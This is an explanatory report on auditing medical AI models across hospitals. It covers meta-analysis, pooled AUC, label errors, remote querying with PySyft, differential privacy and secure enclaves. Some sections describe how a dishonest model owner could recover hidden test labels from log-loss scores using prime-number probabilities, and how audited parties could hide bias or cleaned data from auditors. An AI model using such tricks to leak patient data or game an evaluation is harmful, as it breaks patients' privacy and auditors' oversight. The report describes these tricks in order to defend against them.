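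When each machine had its own threshold, the system flagged 12.7% of all mammograms instead of 18.6% and found two more cancers. It still missed eight of the 35 cancers imaged on the Philips machine. These figures may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers had too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one set of patients and test them on another.

Blum and colleagues suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images. A company executive told them that the training set came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Several other explanations look unlikely. The mammograms came from one screening programme with standardised reading, and the later diagnoses came from the same cancer registry. When the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery, the Philips images still scored about ten points lower than the others. Radiologists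 had no special difficulty with the Philips images. But the researchers can't rule out differences in image quality or processing.

In the Swedish study, all three AI systems did better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips machines are not bad for AI in general. The problem comes from pairing a particular system with a particular machine. An auditor therefore can't assume that a correction that works for one product will work for another.

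Like the Swedish researchers, Blum and colleagues had every individual score. A blind auditor would have received only the sensitivity at each site.

### What an auditor can tell from scores alone

If the auditor has only one average score per hospital for one model, it can't distinguish the five causes, because any of them could have produced the same low score. It can distinguish them better with several kinds of score.

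The simplest additional check is to run several models on the same data. If one model does badly at a hospital where the others do well, the auditor should suspect that model or its container. If all of them do badly, the cause is more likely to be the patients, the images, the labels or the shared preparation software. But the models could also share a weakness. All the FeTS models, for example, had been trained on the same public images, and most were variants of one design.

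It also helps to report separate results for how well a model ranks patients and how well its threshold works. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, tested a commercial system on MRI scans from 252 patients, 42 from each of six British hospitals. The company that makes the system funded the study. With the same threshold at every hospital, specificity ranged from 23% to 83%. At the hospital with 23%, the AUC was 0.89 and the system found every cancer, so it ranked patients reasonably well and the threshold was probably too low for that hospital. At another hospital, the AUC was 0.83 and sensitivity was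 82%, the lowest of the six. A new threshold there could only trade missed cancers for false alarms. Both hospitals had supplied data from earlier patients to train the system. The only hospital that had supplied none had an AUC of 0.92.

A third method can separate patient mix from model failure, at least for models that give each patient a probability of disease. Similar patients are harder to rank, so a model that uses age to predict heart attacks will rank a group aged 20 to 90 much better than a group aged 60 to 65, even if its probabilities are correct for both. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a way to calculate how well a model should rank a given group if its probabilities are right. A drop in this expected figure at a new hospital means the patients there are harder to tell apart, while an actual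 figure well below the expected one means the probabilities are wrong for that hospital. The calculation could run inside the hospital, and only a single number would have to leave.

| Cause | Possible pattern in the scores | Evidence that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix | Most models drop, but their scores for similar patients hold up | Scores broken down by age, tumour size or other features |
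| Scanners | Sites with the same machine drop together, some models more than others | Make and software version of each machine |
| Labelling | Most models drop | A second expert's labels for a sample of cases |
| Software fault | Missing runs, or one model near zero at one site | Log files, and a run on cases with known output |
| Real model failure | One model drops while others do well, or several drop if they share a weakness | Inspection of the failed cases |

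Apart from missing runs, hardly any of these patterns is conclusive. To learn more, the auditor needs information that the hospital must agree to release, and should ask for it before the test begins.

### Combining five hospitals into one result

Suppose the regulator's test covers five hospitals, and it wants to know what share of cancers the tumour model finds. These are invented figures:

| Hospital | Cancers found | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
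|---|---|---|---|
| A | 376 of 400 | 94% | 91% to 96% |
| B | 276 of 300 | 92% | 88% to 95% |
| C | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| D | 42 of 60 | 70% | 57% to 80% |
| E | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50% to 78% |

The model found 900 of the 1,000 cancers, so its pooled sensitivity is 90%. The plain average of the five hospitals' percentages is 82%, and the worst hospital's figure is 65%. All three figures are correct, but the pooled figure gives each cancer equal weight, and 40% of the cancers came from hospital A, while the plain average gives each hospital equal weight. The FeTS organisers also weighted institutions equally in their ranking, so that the largest ones would not decide the winner.

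A manufacturer would prefer to advertise the 90%. For a patient at hospital E, the most relevant figure is 65%, but it is based on only 40 cancers, so the true figure could easily be 55% or 75%.

None of these numbers directly shows what would happen at a sixth hospital. To estimate that, statisticians use methods from meta-analysis, the combining of results from several studies. *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* (Guddat, Grouven and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two models. A fixed-effect model assumes that every hospital has the same true sensitivity and that their results differ only by chance. That is hard to believe here, because the intervals for D and E lie entirely below those for A, B and C. A random-effects model assumes that each hospital has its own true sensitivity, and that these vary around an average with standard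 deviation τ (tau).

The standard calculation, due to the statisticians DerSimonian and Laird, goes like this:

1. Estimate how much chance affects each hospital's result. For a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* cancers, the variance due to chance is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. It is 0.00014 for hospital A and 0.0057 for hospital E.
2. Average the five sensitivities, weighting each by 1/*v*. The result is 91.9%.
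3. Add up the squared distances from this average, each divided by its *v*. The total, called *Q*, is 30.4. If only chance were at work, it would be around 4, the number of hospitals minus one.
4. Calculate what share of *Q* is in excess of chance: *I*<sup>2</sup> = (30.4 − 4)/30.4, or about 87%.
5. Convert the excess into an estimate of τ. It comes to 5.5 percentage points.
6. Average the hospitals again, weighting each by 1/(*v* + τ<sup>2</sup>), which gives small hospitals more influence than before. The new average is 86.5%, with a standard error of 2.9 points.

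The average now has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 92%. This interval describes the uncertainty about the *average* hospital, and it would narrow if more hospitals joined, however much they differed.

For a new hospital, the regulator needs a prediction interval, which also takes account of the differences between hospitals:

86.5% ± 3.18 × √(5.5<sup>2</sup> + 2.9<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 86.5% ± 20 points

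The multiplier of 3.18 is larger than the familiar 1.96 because five hospitals allow only a rough estimate of τ. The interval runs from about 67% to 106%. A model cannot find more than 100% of the cancers, so analysts usually cut the interval off there.

### A better scale

An interval that reaches 106% is a sign of a problem with the method. Its lower end is suspicious too, since one of the five hospitals scored below 67%.

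The problem comes from working directly with percentages. The chance variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* shrinks as *p* approaches 100%, so the three large hospitals with high scores carry 97% of the weight in step 2. Their scores are similar, which makes τ look small. Another standard estimate of τ, which gives every hospital the same weight, is 12.8 points instead of 5.5.

The usual solution is to convert each percentage to a logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before doing the calculation. For sensitivity, this is the logarithm of the number of cancers found for each one missed. Hospital A found 15.7 cancers for each miss, and hospital E found 1.9. Logits can take any value, so the results always convert back to percentages between 0 and 100.

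On this scale the average hardly changes, at 86%, and *I*<sup>2</sup> is 92%, but the prediction interval runs from about 23% to 99%. The two estimates of τ also agree much better, at 0.85 and 0.94.

An interval from 23% to 99% is nearly useless as a forecast, but it is a fairer description of what the regulator can learn about a sixth hospital from five that differ this much. The regulator could respond by testing at more hospitals, by finding out what D and E have in common, or by requiring each new hospital to run its own test before using the model. Even this wide interval is valid only if the five resemble the hospitals where the model will be sold. Hospitals that volunteer for a federated test probably have better computers and more research staff than most.

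Published reviews show the same gap between confidence and prediction intervals. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The average AUC, calculated using logits, was 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. The studies tested different models, so the prediction interval reflects differences between models as well as between hospitals.

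### What *I*<sup>2</sup> does not measure

*I*<sup>2</sup> is the proportion of the observed variation in results that chance does not explain. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* and *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, two guides to interpreting such statistics, both warn against the common assumption that a high *I*<sup>2</sup> means results differ by a large amount. If five hospitals each tested a million cancers and their sensitivities ranged only from 89% to 91%, *I*<sup>2</sup> would be close to 100%, although the differences would hardly matter to a patient. If each hospital tested only a few cancers, *I*<sup>2</sup> could be near zero even though the true sensitivities were far apart.

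Both the proportion and the differences are large for the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected independent tests covering 922,754 patients. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. In one of the independent studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The average over all the tests was 0.65, and *I*<sup>2</sup> was 99.7%. With so many patients, a high *I*<sup>2</sup> was almost inevitable. The range across the nine hospitals is more informative, because it extends from nearly useless to mediocre and lies entirely below Epic's figures.

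The two lowest AUCs came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients. Perhaps their patients were sicker in general, which would make those with sepsis harder to pick out. The scores are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

### Why AUCs cannot simply be averaged

The regulator can add up the cancers found and missed across hospitals and get exactly the sensitivity it would have calculated from the combined records, but this doesn't work for the AUC.

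Take two sites with equal numbers of patients with and without cancer. At site 1, the model gives every patient with cancer a score of 0.9 and every healthy patient 0.6. At site 2, it gives them 0.5 and 0.2. Every patient with cancer scores higher than every healthy patient at the same site, so each site has an AUC of 1, and the average AUC across the two sites is also 1.

If the regulator could combine the patients, it would also compare patients from different sites. There are four kinds of pair, all equally common:

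| Patient with cancer | Healthy patient | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 (0.9) | Site 1 (0.6) | Yes |
| Site 1 (0.9) | Site 2 (0.2) | Yes |
| Site 2 (0.5) | Site 1 (0.6) | No |
| Site 2 (0.5) | Site 2 (0.2) | Yes |

Three of the four are in the correct order, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. In general, if site *i* has *P<sub>i</sub>* patients with the disease and site *j* has *N<sub>j</sub>* without it, and *P* and *N* are the totals, then

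AUC<sub>pooled</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> (*P<sub>i</sub>N<sub>j</sub>* / *PN*) × AUC<sub>*ij*</sub>

where AUC<sub>*ij*</sub> compares the diseased patients of site *i* with the healthy patients of site *j*. Each hospital can calculate only the terms in which *i* and *j* are the same. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes this point for groups of patients in general: a model can rank well within every group and still have a poor overall AUC.

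A threshold of 0.55 would flag every patient at site 1 and nobody at site 2. No single threshold separates the sick from the healthy at both sites, yet the average AUC is still 1 because it leaves out comparisons between patients at different sites. The Philips machine in the Swiss study caused a milder form of the same problem.

Pooling results across sites can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If patients with cancer mostly attend a hospital whose scanner raises all the scores, the difference between scanners inflates the pooled AUC. Schurz and colleagues demonstrated this by combining scans of cancer cases from Philips machines with scans of healthy women from GE machines, which made all three AI systems look better than they were.

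Which AUC the regulator should use depends on the decision the model will support. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) argues that the comparison within each centre matters most when doctors use the model to choose among patients at their own centre. An average of the local AUCs is then a reasonable summary. If every hospital will use the same threshold, the regulator also needs to know whether a score of 0.5 means the same thing everywhere.

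To draw a combined ROC curve for all the hospitals, the regulator needs more than their AUCs. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, a graph of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Some older methods average the hospitals' curves, but *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) notes that this does not recover the combined curve when the hospitals' data differ. More simply, each hospital can divide the scores into, say, 100 bands and report how many sick and how many healthy patients fall into each. The regulator can then add up the counts and draw a close approximation of the combined curve. Each hospital sends 200 numbers instead of one, so it may need to merge bands with few patients or add noise to protect patients' privacy.

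### What the audit report should contain

For the five invented hospitals, a headline of "90% sensitivity" would be accurate and misleading. The regulator's report should give at least:

- the result at each site, with the number of patients and cancers behind it
- a confidence interval for each site and a prediction interval for a new one
- the worst site's result
- every missing or incomplete run, with the reason.

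The audit report should also state the threshold, the versions of the model and the scanner software, and how the auditor weighted the sites in any average. If hospitals don't want to be named, the report can use codes, as the FeTS organisers did.

Confidence intervals from small sites can be misleading. In the prostate study, the hospital with 23% specificity had a reported sensitivity of 100%, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. The published percentages imply that it had only 11 patients with significant cancer. The interval came from bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws patients from the original sample. Because that sample had no missed cancers, none could appear in the redrawn samples. A standard exact calculation for 11 out of 11 gives an interval from about 72% to 100%.

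The worst site's result is easy to over-interpret when there are many sites. If 20 hospitals each test the model on 40 cancers, and its true sensitivity is 90% at all of them, the lowest of the 20 scores will more often than not be 80% or less by chance alone. A low score at a small hospital is therefore a reason to test more patients there before concluding that the model performs worse at that site.

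Missing runs can distort the result because they don't occur at random. An old or unusual computer system may crash the container, and the same hospital may have old or unusual scanners. If hospital E's run had failed, the pooled sensitivity in the example would have risen from 90% to 91%, the plain average from 82% to 86.5%, and the worst result from 65% to 70%. Missing runs can also distort comparisons between models, since a model that crashes at the most difficult hospital can get a better average than one that completes the test there.

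Blum and colleagues handled this well in their Swiss mammography study. They report excluding a whole screening site, with 4,256 examinations, because its machine was incompatible with the AI system until September 2023. They also report that the system could not process another 485 mammograms. A screening programme considering buying the system would want to know both figures, because the system can't help detect cancer at a hospital where it can't run.

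## How can an auditor check test data it cannot read?

A hospital can run the regulator's test exactly as instructed and still report a wrong score if some of its labels are wrong. Suppose the tumour model is right about all 200 of the hospital's patients, but the hospital has mislabelled 20 of them. The model's measured accuracy will be 90%, and a worse model that shared the labellers' mistakes could score higher. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that a computation ran correctly, but not that a radiologist outlined the right part of a scan.

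### Errors in the FeTS labels

After the FeTS competition, the organisers obtained the test cases that hospitals were able to share, covering 1,201 patients from 16 institutions, and one organiser looked through them for such mistakes. Zenk and colleagues report major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), with a median of five per institution.

Some outlines were empty, very noisy or badly drawn. Some scans were duplicates, and in others the software had failed to align the images or remove the skull properly. A subtler mistake, found in 43 cases, was marking blood as tumour. Both look bright after an injection of contrast agent, but blood also looks bright on the scan taken before the injection. In another 46 cases the edge of the tumour core was debatable. The organisers didn't count these as errors, because the labelling rules leave room for disagreement.

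Removing the bad cases did not significantly change the results, perhaps because the training data contain some of the same mistakes. This offers limited reassurance, because a model that has learned to mark blood as tumour is scored as correct wherever the labellers made the same mistake.

Inspecting 1,201 brain scans is slow, so the organisers also tried ranking the cases by how well each label agreed with the output of the model that won BraTS 2021. The fifth of cases with the lowest agreement contained 54.4% of the major errors. That is about 68 errors in 240 cases, or 28%, compared with about 6% in the remaining cases.

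A hospital could use this shortcut without releasing anything. It would run the strong model, rank its own cases and ask a second expert to recheck the bottom fifth. Based on the FeTS figures, the expert would find just over half of the errors. Most of the rechecked labels would be right, because the model also disagrees with a correct label when it gets a difficult case wrong.

Rechecking only the cases with low agreement can also favour some models over others. Many of the FeTS hospitals had made their labels by having three existing models draw the outlines and a specialist correct them. If the specialist missed a mistake, the label probably still matches the output of any similar model, so the ranking won't flag it. The recheck therefore removes the errors that hurt the strong model but leaves the ones that help it.

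The organisers could measure this only because some hospitals were able to share their cases afterwards. More than half of the test set remained inaccessible to them, and the error rate in that part is unknown.

### Checks that leave the data in place

If the hospitals can't share any cases, the regulator still has several ways to check them.

| Check | How it works | What it can find | What it misses |
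|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sanity checks | Software looks for damaged files, empty labels and duplicates | Broken or incomplete data | Plausible labels that are wrong |
| Summary statistics | The hospital releases counts of patients by age, scanner, diagnosis and so on | An odd mix of patients, or too few cancers | Wrong labels on individual scans |
| Reference model | A model of known performance runs on the hospital's data | Mixed-up scan types, or labels that are wrong throughout | Scattered errors |
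| Planted cases | The auditor adds cases whose answers it already knows | Faulty software and, sometimes, careless labelling | Errors confined to the hospital's own cases |
| Cleared inspector | Someone with legal permission reads a random sample at the hospital | Wrong labels and unsuitable patients | Rare errors, and patients left out of the dataset |
| Fingerprint | The hospital registers a hash of the dataset before the test | Later changes to the data | Anything that was wrong from the start |

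Sanity checks would have caught the empty outlines and duplicate scans in FeTS, but probably not the blood marked as tumour. An earlier study ran such checks on labels from the FeTS hospitals and still missed errors.

The FeTS organisers also ran a reference model at every site, on practice cases to test the software and on local cases to test the data. This is good at finding large faults. If a model that normally has a Dice score of 0.9 gets 0.3 at one hospital, something is probably wrong with the files or the labels. A score of 0.85 is harder to interpret, since either faulty data or harder cases could explain it.

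If the auditor plants labelled scans just before the model runs, they test only the software. Planting unlabelled scans before the hospital's radiologists begin work also tests the radiologists. The staff must not be able to tell which scans are planted, but a scan from a different make of machine could be easy to spot.

A cleared inspector provides the best evidence about labels and needs to read only a small random sample of scans. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one error. If the inspector reads a sample of 60 and finds no errors, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. The scans never leave the hospital, but the hospital needs a legal basis for showing them to an outsider.

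The inspection is more convincing when combined with a fingerprint. The hospital first registers a separate hash for each record, and the regulator then chooses records to inspect at random. The hospital can't alter the labels in those records without changing the records' hashes.

These checks work better against carelessness than against dishonesty. Before registering a dataset, a hospital could remove the patients the model gets wrong, and an inspector might still find every remaining label correct. Statistical tests may also miss the manipulation. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) constructed samples that hid a model's bias and in some cases still passed tests of whether they represented the full dataset. This was harder with larger samples, and they advise auditors not to let the audited party choose the sample.

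The best defence is a list of patients from somewhere else, such as the one VAI-B's researchers drew up from hospital records and the Swedish breast cancer register. A regulator without such access could at least compare totals. If a cancer registry recorded 60 breast cancers at a hospital in a given year but the hospital's dataset for that year contains 45, the hospital should have to explain the difference.

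### Sending questions to the data

Auditors often think of new questions after seeing the first answers, and remote querying lets them ask those questions. The auditor writes a program, the data holder runs it on the hidden data, and the auditor receives only the result. The best-known tool for this is PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined.

OpenMined's tutorial follows a researcher who wants to analyse a cancer centre's records. *Part 3* of the tutorial covers the researcher's side and *Part 4* the data holder's:

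1. The data holder puts the real data on its own server, along with mock data, which are invented records with the same structure.
2. The researcher downloads the mock data, writes the analysis code and tests it on them.
3. The researcher submits the code with a description of its purpose. If the researcher tries to run it on the real data before approval, PySyft returns an error.
4. The data holder reads the code, runs it on the mock data and the real data, and looks at both results.
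5. The data holder approves or denies the request. After approval, the researcher can retrieve the real result.

The code can be restricted to particular datasets and to a set number of runs.

Mock data are useful only for finding bugs. OpenMined's *PySyft* guide warns that results computed on them are meaningless as answers to the research question. Mock data can also give false confidence. If the real records have missing values or odd spellings that the mock records lack, the code may run without an error and still give a wrong answer.

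The auditor cannot see the data, but the data holder can see both the data and the auditor's code. In the tutorial, the data holder also sees the real result before the auditor does. A hospital has good reason to check the result first, because it might identify a patient. But a company under audit could use the same check to block an embarrassing result. An auditor should insist on publishing a list of the requests that the data holder refused.

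### Searching a private training set

PySyft can also help auditors check training data that AI developers keep from them. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. The trial tested whether an outsider could find out if a private training set contained information about particular biological agents.

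The organisations chose three fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, but they also included a non-public set from the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which contained many documents about the three stand-ins.

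The evaluator wrote a keyword search using a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives a document a high score for a word that appears often in that document and rarely in the rest of the collection. EleutherAI approved the code and ran it. The search flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and gave the evaluator a summary, so the evaluator never saw the documents.

| Search term | Precision (share of flagged documents that were relevant) | Recall (share of relevant documents that were flagged) |
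|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The evaluator wanted only a yes-or-no answer, and the search was good enough to give one. It did best on "subtilis", probably because writers have fewer other ways to refer to it. For RSV, about nine in ten flagged documents were irrelevant, and the search missed four in ten of the relevant ones. Many of the missed documents were about products and laboratory reagents.

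The researchers could calculate precision and recall only because they knew which documents were about the agents. In a real audit, nobody may know this, so if a search finds nothing, the data may be clean or the search may be bad. OpenMined concludes that evaluators should measure how well their method works before they send it. An auditor could also ask the developer to plant some known documents in the collection, though a dishonest developer could make sure the search found only those.

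More seriously, the evaluator had no proof that EleutherAI had run the search as written, or on the promised data. EleutherAI had no motive to cheat in a joint demonstration, but a developer that had trained a model on dangerous material could run the search on a cleaned copy of its training set and send the evaluator a reassuring summary. OpenMined lists this as a problem for future work. A fingerprint would show that the dataset hadn't changed since the developer registered it, but not that the developer had trained the model on it.

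### Recommendations at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

In 2023, outside researchers used PySyft to study the systems that choose what people see on two commercial platforms. The project came out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to act against extremist content online. New Zealand and France launched the Call after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook.

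Four researchers sent queries to Dailymotion, a French video platform, and to LinkedIn, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website. One researcher gathered descriptive statistics for the others to build on. According to OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the post at the top of one user's feed in one session. LinkedIn required the researchers to add noise to their results and gave each researcher a privacy budget, which limits how much all the answers together can reveal about any one user.

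*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one of the Dailymotion studies. Dailymotion uploaded data linking each video to how strongly its algorithm had recommended it, and supplied mock data. The researchers asked whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

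OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports another analysis, which found that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of the recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. An outsider would struggle to establish these facts about the platforms' real behaviour by browsing. However, none of the analyses OpenMined describes measured extremist content, which was the reason for the Christchurch Call.

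The case study goes too far in claiming that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. According to the same page, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Beers and Toner point out that the companies could refuse any question, and that a company could delete records before an audit. The project was also not fully independent of the companies. OpenMined announced that Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had pledged $500,000 to the initiative.

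### What a precise score gives away

Every result that leaves a hospital reveals something about its patients, and a precise score can reveal a surprising amount. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, showed how to recover the labels of a hidden test set from a common measure called log-loss. For each patient, it takes the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The log-loss of *n* patients is

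log-loss = −(1/*n*) × ln(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is that probability for patient *i*. The attacker chooses the model's probabilities so that every possible set of diagnoses produces a different score. Prime numbers make this easy. In the researchers' example, recast here with patients, the attacker gives each of five patients a prime *q* and sets the predicted probability of cancer to *q*/(1 + *q*).

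| Patient | Prime | Predicted probability of cancer | True diagnosis (hidden) | Probability given to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | Healthy | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | Cancer | 3/4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5/6 | Cancer | 5/6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7/8 | Healthy | 1/8 |
| 5 | 11 | 11/12 | Cancer | 11/12 |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 165/6,912, so the hospital reports a log-loss of 0.747. The attacker knows the denominator, because 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912 whatever the diagnoses are. Working backwards from the score, even rounded to three decimal places, gives 165, which factors into primes only as 3 × 5 × 11. Patients 2, 3 and 5 therefore have cancer.

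With more patients, the products soon exceed the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the attacker has to recover a few labels at a time. Aggarwal and colleagues did this using one score for every five cases. Without using the contents of the records, they recovered every label in four real datasets, including one of 569 tumours labelled benign or malignant and one of 25,000 film reviews.

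In a federated test, a dishonest model owner could build these probabilities into its model. The owner would learn the diagnoses in the order the model processed the patients, but not the patients' names. But if it already had someone's scan, it could program the model to recognise that scan and reveal that person's diagnosis. It could also use the recovered diagnoses to cheat on a later test with the same data.

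Other measures leak labels too. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) cites an attack that recovers all the labels from AUC scores, using at most two scores per test case. A single accuracy score reveals much less. On 500 cases it can take only 501 values, enough to convey about nine yes-or-no facts. A hospital can therefore protect its patients quite well by rounding its scores and limiting how many it releases.

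Refusing to report on small groups is another common precaution, but it is easy to get around. Suppose a hospital reports that 12 of its 41 female patients had cancer, and then that 11 of the 40 under the age of 80 did. Both groups are fairly large, but anyone who knows who the one woman aged 80 or older is can work out that she had cancer. LinkedIn refused to estimate the size of audiences below 300 people. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) reports getting around that limit by combining repeated queries, and recommends replacing such improvised rules with differential privacy.

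### Adding the right amount of noise

Differential privacy limits what published results can reveal about any one person, whatever else the reader knows. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one patient's record. A method *M* for producing results is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. With ε = 1, no result can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with one version of the patient's record as with the other. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the patient had cancer could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

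To achieve this, the hospital adds random noise in proportion to the largest change that a single record could make. If a hospital tests a model on *n* patients, changing one record changes the accuracy by at most 1/*n*. The usual choice is noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides:

released accuracy = true accuracy + Laplace(1/(*n*ε))

The standard deviation of this noise is √2/(*n*ε). With ε = 1, it is about 0.3 percentage points for 500 patients, which hardly matters, but about 7 points for a subgroup of 20.

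Log-loss needs more care because it has no upper limit. A model's owner can raise the score as far as they like by having the model give the true answer a probability near zero, and so outweigh any fixed amount of noise. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), by the researchers who devised the prime-number attack, proves that labels can be recovered from a single score at any noise level. In practice, the numbers this requires become too large to use. In the researchers' earlier experiments, a single score revealed 12 labels reliably with noise of up to 0.01, and revealed six with noise of up to 1. The hospital can prevent the attack by capping the penalty for each patient and matching the noise to the cap.

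Whoever adds the noise also has to be honest about it. A hospital that wanted the model to look good could keep redrawing the noise until it got a flattering score.

### Privacy against subgroup analysis

Noise does the most damage in small groups. The table compares it with ordinary chance variation, for a model whose true accuracy is 90%.

| Patients | Standard deviation due to chance | Standard deviation of the noise, ε = 1 |
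|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 7.1 points |

The effect of chance shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, but the noise shrinks in proportion to the number itself. For this model, the noise is larger than the effect of chance below about 22 patients. A result from 20 patients would not be very informative even without the noise, and the noise makes it less so. If the model is right for only 70% of those 20 patients, the regulator could easily receive a figure of 80% or more.

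Repeated questions make the problem worse, because the ε values of all the results about the same patients add up. A hospital therefore sets a total ε budget. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* describes software that enforces such a budget automatically. Each patient is in only one age band, so every band can use the full budget, as long as the sizes of the bands aren't secret. Breakdowns that overlap have to share the budget. If the regulator wants results by age, sex, scanner and tumour size with a total ε of 1, each breakdown gets 0.25, and the noise on a group of 20 rises to 28 points.

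Comparing models also uses up the privacy budget. If a hospital with 500 patients divided a total ε of 1 equally among the 41 FeTS models, the noise on each model's accuracy would have a standard deviation of nearly 12 points, making the comparison useless. More sophisticated accounting can reduce how much of the budget many queries use, but not to zero.

The regulator could ask for a larger ε. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, Apple uses 2 for health statistics and between 8 and 16 for some search and browser features, counted per user per day. With ε = 8, the noise on a group of 20 falls below one point, but the formal guarantee is weak because e<sup>8</sup> is almost 3,000.

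Hospitals often have few of the patients for whom a model is most likely to fail, such as people with a rare tumour, people from an ethnic minority or people scanned on an unusual machine. The strongest privacy protection therefore hides the results that the regulator most needs. Leaving out small groups has the same effect. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (2020) explains that LinkedIn published only hiring reports with large enough counts, which reduced the number of reports.

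Pooling results from several hospitals reduces the effect of the noise. If ten hospitals each have 20 patients with a rare tumour and each adds its own noise at ε = 1, the noise on the combined accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, compared with 7 for a single hospital. If they could add up their counts without revealing them and add noise only once, it would be 0.7 points. The regulator would then learn how the model performs on that tumour across the ten hospitals, but not whether it fails at a particular one.

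If the law allows it, a hospital could also give the regulator exact subgroup figures in confidence, so that only the published report needs noise.

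## How does a secure enclave hide the model and the test from each other?

A secure enclave encrypts its memory, so a hospital could test the tumour model in one without being able to copy the weights, and an AI company could run an auditor's test in one without being able to read the questions.

But a dishonest operator could run a different program from the agreed one and send back a made-up score. Trask and colleagues therefore want an enclave to guarantee both privacy and veracity. Encryption provides privacy, meaning that the operator can't see the data, and attestation provides veracity, meaning that the agreed program ran.

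### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Early enclaves protected one program at a time and had too little memory for most AI models. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a complete computer. Intel will retire its older design, SGX, in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

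The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, the rest of the system can't protect the model or the test.

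When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. An employee of the cloud company who copied this memory would get only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it saves to disk with keys that exist only in the protected memory.

Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's recent GPUs can start in a confidential mode, which encrypts the link to the main processor and the links between GPUs. The GPU also issues its own attestation report.

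Encryption stops the operator from reading the data, but the program inside the enclave could still send it anywhere, so the users need to know what that program is. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one, called a measurement, before handing over control. The layers include the firmware, the core of the operating system, the container software and the application.

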